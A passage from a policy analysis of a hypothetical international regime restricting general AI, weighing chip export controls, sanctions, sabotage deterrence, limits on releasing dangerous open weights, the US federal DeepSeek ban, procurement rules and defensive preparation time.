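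In November 2026, BIS instead attached conditions to the chips. Its interim rule took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule also covers data centres that take on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days.

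The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second each, these could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, which is ten times MIRI's proposed limit but a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. A Chinese developer that wanted 40,000 H100-equivalents, enough to match Grok 4's training run within a year, would have to rent just under the limit at more than fifty sites and then train across them. That would be very difficult today. But experts Tang and Tran consulted warned that if developers could split a job across about ten clusters, monitoring thresholds would have to be ten times lower. Cloud companies would then have to compare payments and usage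 patterns across many accounts, most held by lawful customers.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the Commerce Department may punish countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements. Chip factories also face tighter checks, which should make it harder for companies like Huawei to get processors made abroad.

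These measures put pressure on countries whose help a tool-only regime would need. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing across South-East Asia, according to iNews24's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026). Indonesia and Brazil have signed up to China's new AI organisation. However, shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips, and such a law would be very useful to inspectors.

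For a tool-only regime, the rule's main flaw is that it depends on where a customer has its headquarters. A Chinese company that wants to train a narrow medical system on 1,000 rented H100s faces the same licence requirement as one building a general agent, while a French company can rent the same chips for either purpose. The rule does exempt commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use. A better-designed regime could also exempt other narrow systems, provided inspectors could check what the chips were doing.

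The length of the delay these controls cause depends on the developer. A start-up that has no chips in China could lose its only way to train a large model. A company with 100,000 H200s of its own could still complete a run the size of Grok 4's in under five months. For China as a whole, Gan's model suggests an initial delay of little more than a month, even if the controls halve the growth of research capacity.

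The longer-term effect could be greater, especially from controls on chipmaking equipment, which Just Security says still impose meaningful costs and delays. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. A tool-only regime has a different and harder goal, which is to keep every holdout below a fixed level of capability.

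### What export controls can do about published weights

Chip controls work against future models, which still have to be trained, but they do far less about models that have already been published. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights would fill the memory of 35 H100s. A group with slightly more than 35 could run the model, and a data centre just below the November threshold could run about twenty copies. Chip controls therefore can't stop a well-funded criminal group from running a copy.

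In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints". Chips are the most obvious chokepoint, whether a developer buys or rents them. Access to closed models is another, because a government can order the company that runs them to refuse a customer. The June order against Anthropic showed how quickly such an order can work.

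Closed models also matter because followers can distil them by training on their outputs. Sun describes an earlier proposal by Khawam for phased, escalating sanctions on Chinese companies that do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have formed a coalition to counter distillation. In Gan's model, defences against it could delay a follower more than chip controls do. Companies would have to maintain these defences during a freeze, but a follower that already had enough outputs would lose little.

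The US government has no comparable control over model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export-control category for them but exempted published weights, because officials judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. The Trump administration never enforced the category, and the November rule removed it. Even a revived category would be hard to enforce against a Chinese company publishing from servers in China.

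### Sanctions that Washington held back

A government can also punish a developer directly. The main American tool is the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to the foreign companies on it, and that licence is hard to get. The president can also freeze a company's assets and block its transactions.

In 2025 a committee of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the list. The agencies had flagged all of them as national-security risks, and a State Department official had accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the administration still had not listed them by June 2026 because it feared raising tensions with Beijing.

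This is a bad sign for a tool-only regime that would rely on sanctions. The officials responsible had already made the case for the penalty, which was mild compared with the embargoes that supporters of a middle-power coalition propose. A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that Washington would also hesitate to enforce a ban on general AI. But the administration is not always so cautious. It issued the November chip rule shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi. It may find it easier to restrict what American companies sell than to name a famous Chinese company as a threat, or it may have become more worried about AI in the meantime.

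A listing would also have done little to stop DeepSeek from publishing. The Entity List restricts what a company can obtain from American suppliers, which might hardly delay a developer that already has its chips. It doesn't stop anyone from downloading the company's models, and a developer that gives its weights away has few sales to lose. Listing CXMT might have had more effect, because a shortage of advanced memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's production of AI chips. Sanctions on a supplier of scarce parts could delay a holdout by months.

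Sun argues that American sanctions apply only to particular transactions, and that no US law can stop a Chinese city from subsidising AI companies. He would pay more attention to researchers. By his figures, about 47% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had done their first degree in China, so American immigration policy can affect how many of them work for Chinese companies. A tool-only regime would have less to offer these researchers, because its members could not employ them to build general AI. It would have to attract them with work on safety and narrow systems, or with money.

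### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterring a race to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger them all. Rivals would therefore disable such a project before it succeeded. If every government expected this, none would gain by starting one.

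The threatened actions would begin with spying and covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. To reduce the risk of war, Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to explain these steps to each other in advance and to build data centres far from cities. They believe the major powers already face roughly this threat from each other, because large AI projects are hard to protect. Article XII of MIRI's proposed treaty contains a similar threat.

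A government can't stop a project it doesn't know about. Even if intelligence services find a data centre, training a forbidden model there may look much the same from outside as serving customers.

Deterrence can work even when detection is uncertain, though. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint and 3.2 from a successful breakout. If sabotage left a caught country with nothing, a 22% chance of being caught and stopped would be enough to make restraint the better choice. If the country thought its rivals would act on only half of the breakout attempts they discovered, the chance of discovery would have to be 44%. A state that openly refuses to join may not hide its programme, in which case its rivals' willingness to act would matter more than their ability to detect.

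Attacks on Chinese AI projects could escalate. China has nuclear weapons and could retaliate against its attackers' data centres, which would still be running their frozen models. It might also mistake limited sabotage for the start of a larger attack. Supporters reply that the early steps are mild and that each side would have time to back down, but mild steps also achieve less. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so an interrupted run can resume from the last copy. Destroying chips would cause longer delays, but even Huawei's large Horinger site holds less than 3% of China's computing power.

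AI progress has no obvious point at which a rival must act. If governments act too early, they risk a war over an ordinary model, and if they wait, they may be too late. They could set a measurable threshold, such as an undeclared training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. Supporters can also argue for leaving the threshold somewhat vague, because a cautious state will then stay well below it, though a less cautious one might keep testing it.

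The threshold problem is worse for a tool-only regime than for the original proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, which aims to deter a bid for superintelligence. A government might plausibly risk a war to stop such a bid. But a tool-only regime also forbids much weaker systems, such as an agent that runs a freight company's purchasing, and few people would believe a threat to bomb a data centre over such an agent. Sabotage could at best deter the most extreme violations, so the regime would need other ways to deal with the rest.

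Threatening to attack a developer could also cause the release that the threat was meant to prevent. A developer that expected an attack could send copies of the model's weights abroad or publish them early, so that nobody could take the work away.

### A bargain limited to dangerous releases

A state that refuses to give up general AI might still agree not to publish the weights of models above a certain danger level. Under such an agreement, China, for example, could still train any model it liked, use it at home and sell access abroad. Members would still face Chinese competition, but criminals and small states could no longer download the strongest Chinese models.

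China would gain some security, since anyone can use a published Chinese model to attack Chinese banks and power grids. It could also ask for something in return, such as a US promise to keep DeepSeek off the Entity List for as long as the company complied, or permission for companies in member states to use Chinese models that passed the tests. Offering chips would be worse because they would help China train its next model, and Beijing has shown limited interest in depending on American chips.

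The two sides would need a test, and one candidate is the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the British and American AI institutes used in July. A rule could bar developers from publishing any model that, with its safeguards removed, completed the whole attack in at least five out of ten attempts. On the July results, Moonshot could still have published Kimi K3, while the developers of the two strongest closed models would have had to keep theirs private. Open models are four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so the rule might begin to affect Chinese releases within a year. Biological risks would need a separate test, which is harder to design.

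Checking compliance would be much easier than checking a ban on training. Anyone can download published weights and run the test, so inspectors would not have to enter data centres. A breach would be obvious but impossible to undo, so testers would need access before publication. They would also need to set the pass mark below the limit, since a user could train a model that narrowly passed until it exceeded the limit. Thieves would have more reason to steal the models that developers kept private.

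Beijing could enforce its side of the bargain through the export licences it proposed in October. Washington might find its side harder to enforce, because it would have to hold American companies to the same limit while Bessent and the House chairmen are calling for stronger American open models. France would also have to join, since otherwise Mistral could publish models that Moonshot was barred from releasing.

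### What each measure buys

The table ranks the measures by how much they would probably help a tool-only regime today. The figures from Gan's model illustrate relative size and are not forecasts.

| Measure | What it buys | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips, memory and equipment | A smaller Chinese chip industry until about 2030, and at first perhaps a month or two of delay | Existing chips, smuggling and Chinese production |
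| A bargain on dangerous releases | No delay in training, but fewer dangerous models in circulation | One breach, theft or release from another country |
| Defences against distillation | About three months if they halve what the follower learns | Outputs already collected, or independent progress |
| Sanctions on named companies | Months if they hit a scarce supplier, little if they hit a developer | Governments decline to impose them |
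| Threats of sabotage | Possibly years if believed, otherwise nothing | Retaliation, or early publication of the model |

Chip controls come first because governments already use them and they affect every future model. The release bargain comes second because it is the only measure here that directly affects publication. Someone who worries mainly about criminals and terrorists would rank it first, while someone who fears that China will build superintelligence in private would rank it near the bottom.

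The measures also interfere with one another. Sun argues that chip controls make Chinese companies depend more on subsidised domestic chips and therefore on the state. He quotes Kyle Chan, who told Congress in April that the controls had stimulated a national effort to build a chip supply chain that could resist them. Tang and Tran warn that each new condition can shorten how long China depends on American technology. If China makes its own chips, members can no longer threaten to cut off its supply, and inspectors lose the easiest place to count new chips. Sabotage would do even more damage, because Chinese officials would be very unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to data centres that the inspectors' governments had threatened to attack.

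Members could reduce this conflict by saying in advance what would end the pressure. The Montreal Protocol let a non-member trade freely if it followed the rules, but the November chip rule offers Chinese companies no similar exemption. BIS could promise licences to any company that declared its large training runs and let inspectors check them, wherever it was based. China might still refuse, but its companies would have a commercial reason to ask their government to accept these terms.

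## Protection at home when coverage stays partial

If outside pressure fails and a foreign general model is already on the internet, a member state can still make rules for its own territory. It can limit who uses the model, supply permitted tools that do the same jobs, strengthen its defences, or keep the option of building general AI itself. The US government provided a small example of limits on use in October 2026, though its reasons had little to do with general AI.

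### The ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies

On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already use. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, so an agency can't keep an American supplier's chatbot that runs on one. An agency has 60 days to request an exception, for example because removal would stop it from doing essential work (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026).

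DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, after a federal council on procurement security recommended the ban. The law gives the government strong control over its own purchases, including those from domestic suppliers. A federal appeals court read the law broadly when it backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

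The order does not cover national security systems, but Congress had already barred DeepSeek from those of the intelligence agencies, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that the order also applies to the agencies' contractors and subcontractors. Other businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

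DHS worries mainly that employees' prompts will travel to servers in China, where the government can demand access. That danger largely disappears if an agency runs the weights on its own machines, but DHS adds that the models may contain malware. Neither concern is about autonomy or generality. The order would remove a small DeepSeek model that sorts mail and leave a general agent from Mistral in place. A tool-only rule would do the reverse, and officials would have to judge what each system can do, which is much harder than looking up who made it.

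China objected the same day. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far. The commerce ministry said the order ignored the consensus between the two countries' leaders, and it promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests. A ban covering private companies would presumably bring a stronger reaction.

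Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst whom Zhang quotes, expects the ban to raise agencies' costs but do little to slow the spread of Chinese models, because anyone can run them independently. Zhang writes for a state-run newspaper, but usage figures support the point about spread. Every week since February, Chinese models have handled more than 30% of the tokens that American companies process through OpenRouter, with a peak of 46%.

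South Korea shows the limits of an agency ban more clearly. Its foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025. About 19 months later, the attacker in the bank breaches reportedly used a DeepSeek model. The ministries had wanted to prevent leaks of their own data, and their ban did not restrict anyone who already had the model's weights.

### Purchasing, hosting and disclosure

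A government can also attach conditions to the AI it buys. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, introduced a standard contract clause for language models on 19 October 2026. The clause doesn't cover AI that contractors use only internally (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A company could therefore sell the government a permitted tool that its engineers wrote with a forbidden agent.

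Under the clause, contractors need not pass its rules on foreign control down to subcontractors for a "fully open" model, whose code and training data are public along with its weights. Models with only open weights get no such exemption. The distinction makes sense for finding hidden flaws, since outsiders can inspect how a fully open model was made. But a tool-only regime should not favor fully open models, because a fully open general agent is at least as easy to copy and improve as one with only open weights.

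Rules on hosting would reach more private users. In 2026 American officials discussed an executive order that would make US companies guarantee the security of any Chinese model they host and accept liability if someone compromised it. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that this and similar proposals stalled over fears that they would harm innovation. By July officials preferred to discourage Chinese models gradually, through procurement and security warnings. David Sacks objected that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

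Liability would probably lead many cloud companies to drop the riskiest models even without an outright ban. That would matter most for the largest models, which few customers can run on their own hardware. A bank with its own servers could keep using the dropped models, as could anyone who rented machines abroad.

All these limits work better if officials know where a model came from. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products. An agency may then have a product that contains DeepSeek but doesn't mention it on the label. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls such products a major tracking challenge. Requiring suppliers to disclose a model's origin would get that information from the honest ones, but someone would still have to check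 the others.

| Limit | Users it reaches | Users it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in agencies | Agencies and the companies working for them | Other firms and all private individuals |
| Purchasing conditions | Firms of any size that sell AI to the government | Contractors' internal use, firms without government customers, individuals |
| Duties on hosting companies | Agencies, firms and individuals that rent access at home | Anyone with suitable hardware or a foreign host |
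| Disclosure of origin | Firms that sell AI products, and through them agencies and other buyers | Private use, and sellers who lie |

The limits can also influence companies they don't bind. A software firm that sells to both government agencies and private customers may drop DeepSeek for all of them rather than maintain two versions of its product. Experts cited in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect some effect of this kind. An individual who can run the model on their own computer and has no government customers has no such reason to stop using it.

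### Whether permitted tools can compete

People have less reason to break a rule if a legal product does the job. Huawei's history in the United States supports this. In 2012 a congressional committee warned that the company's network equipment was a threat, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and the warning alone didn't give them another product to buy.

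A tool-only regime could fund good permitted systems for translation, document review, customer service and medical diagnosis, and much of the current demand for Chinese models is for jobs like these. But the House report finds that the United States lacks an open-weight competitor at the price and performance buyers want, even though American developers are free to build general AI. Developers in a tool-only regime would start with the same price problem and would also be barred from offering some abilities that their foreign competitors could offer.

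Subsidies can offset a permitted tool's higher price more easily than its weaker abilities. Suppose the tool costs 10 cents per insurance claim and a foreign agent costs 2 cents. If each claim also takes two minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour, the totals are $1.10 and $1.02, and a subsidy of 8 cents removes the difference. But if the tool can't finish the claim alone and the clerk has to spend ten minutes on it, each claim costs $5 even if the government gives the tool away, almost five times as much as with the agent.

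Substitutes should therefore work well where a narrow system is as good as a general one, but badly where the buyer is paying for autonomy. A freeze like the one MIRI proposes would only postpone the problem.

The price gap may narrow without subsidies. According to the House report, Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If Chinese companies start charging more, permitted tools will become more attractive. But the companies can't raise the price of weights already released under free licences. A criminal who wants a hacking agent also won't switch to a medical tool because the price gap has narrowed.

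### A few months to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, suggested a way to protect people who never use the forbidden model. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she observes that the first developer to reach a new capability pays a great deal for it, and that the cost then falls until many others can afford it. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and would use it to prepare for the capability's arrival, because trying to stop the spread permanently would require ever more intrusive control over computing.

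Cybersecurity had such an interval in 2026. Selected defenders had access to Claude Mythos Preview from April, about four months before Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in August, so they could look for flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. According to the House committee, anyone can now remove GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Four months can be enough for a browser company to find a flaw, fix it and send the update to most users automatically. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's maker to approve new software, then take the scanner out of service to install it. Attackers can also learn from a fix where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox demonstrated, so the fix has to be installed within days.

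Governments are slower than browser companies. DHS published the DeepSeek order 88 days after its stated original release date of 24 July. Agencies may have seen it earlier, but a government that takes three months to announce a ban on one company's products would have little of a four-month warning left for harder work. A few months are therefore probably enough for well-equipped defenders with early access to the strongest model, but too few for most hospitals, small firms and local authorities.

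Members of a tool-only regime would get less warning of new capabilities once a holdout overtook their models. Just after a freeze, members would still have the strongest models, including private ones, and could see roughly what the followers would be able to do next. Once overtaken, they would no longer reach new capabilities first. Their only public notice might be the time between a foreign model's launch and the release of its weights, which was 11 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Members would therefore have to do most of their preparation in the early years, when the threat looked smallest and funding was hardest to get.

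### A guarded programme for defence

A member state could gain warning time by keeping some general AI under guard. In the mildest version, a sealed government laboratory would train no models itself. It would run each new offshore model as soon as it appeared, test what the model could attack, and pass the results to hospitals, banks and software companies. The laboratory would add little danger because the weights would already be public, but it would learn about a model no earlier than a criminal who downloaded it the same day.

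The programme would have to train its own models to see a capability before it is released. In Gan's example, that would take less than 1% of a leader's computing power. The programme could then find flaws early and keep a team together in case the regime collapsed.

As a precedent, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member hold up to one tonne in total of the most tightly controlled chemicals for purposes that include research and protection against chemical weapons. That is enough to test gas masks but far too little to fight a war. AI models have no comparable safe quantity, because a state that has trained one can copy it onto as many chips as it can find.

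Inspectors could limit the programme's chips instead. But a defence programme able to keep up with a holdout would need at least as many chips as the holdout had, and perhaps more than the 40,000 or so H100-equivalents that the regime would try to deny any outsider. Other members would have to trust that the programme was defensive, and those that didn't would want their own. Each new programme would give thieves another target, and outsiders could fairly complain that members had kept what they asked everyone else to give up.

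The programme is also hard to reconcile with the case for the ban. If nobody can control general AI, a guarded laboratory might cause the accident that the regime exists to prevent. People who worry mainly about criminals using published models have good reason to accept that risk, but those who fear loss of control would do better to support only the laboratory that trains no models, at least until researchers know how to contain a stronger one.

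### Loosening the rules when a holdout advances

Members could instead agree in advance to relax the ban if a holdout passed a stated level. Governments would then find it easier to join, knowing they would not have to let a rival pull ahead indefinitely. The rule might also restrain the holdout, which would lose the benefit of the members' restraint if it passed that level.

If a foreign model's weights were published, members could test it to find out what it can do. A private model would be harder to assess, because members would have to rely on intelligence reports that few people could check. Companies that wanted to build general AI again would have strong reasons to believe the most alarming report, as would defence ministries.

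Even an accurate trigger could gradually undo the regime by turning it into a race in which members always follow the holdout. Suppose members raise their compute cap each time a holdout exceeds it, and the holdout's largest training runs grow fivefold a year, as frontier runs have recently. The cap would rise tenfold in about 17 months. The members' newer models would also give the holdout better models to distil, helping it exceed the next cap sooner.

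Members could reduce this danger by loosening limits on use before limits on training. If a foreign model exceeded the agreed level on a cybersecurity test, for instance, licensed security teams could use it to protect hospitals and power grids from attackers who already had the weights. Nobody in the regime would have to train anything stronger. The permission could expire after six months unless members renewed it. The DeepSeek order's exceptions for essential work are a rough template, although a broad exception would soon let ordinary offices use the forbidden agent.

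This narrower trigger would do little for a member that feared a rival's private military AI. Only resuming AI training could counter that threat, and that would take time. The promise to loosen the rules is therefore most reassuring to members with a trained team and idle chips, which in practice means those that have kept a guarded programme. A small member with neither would get much less protection.

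### What the regime still achieves

A regime reduced to these measures would still stop its own developers from advancing general AI, and a follower that had depended on those developers would probably slow down. It could also keep general agents out of most government offices, banks and power companies, where an unsupervised mistake could hurt many people. Those organisations keep records, have something to lose and mostly obey the law. If one of them used a forbidden agent and caused harm, a court could hold it responsible.

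The freight company in Rotterdam would probably comply too, and would still lose customers to competitors in Shenzhen. Criminals would still have the agent, but any hospital that had used the warning time would be better defended against them. These results would be useful to a government that mainly fears accidents with widely used agents. If it fears that a holdout will build superintelligence, the only benefit of domestic rules is any delay that results from its own developers' restraint.
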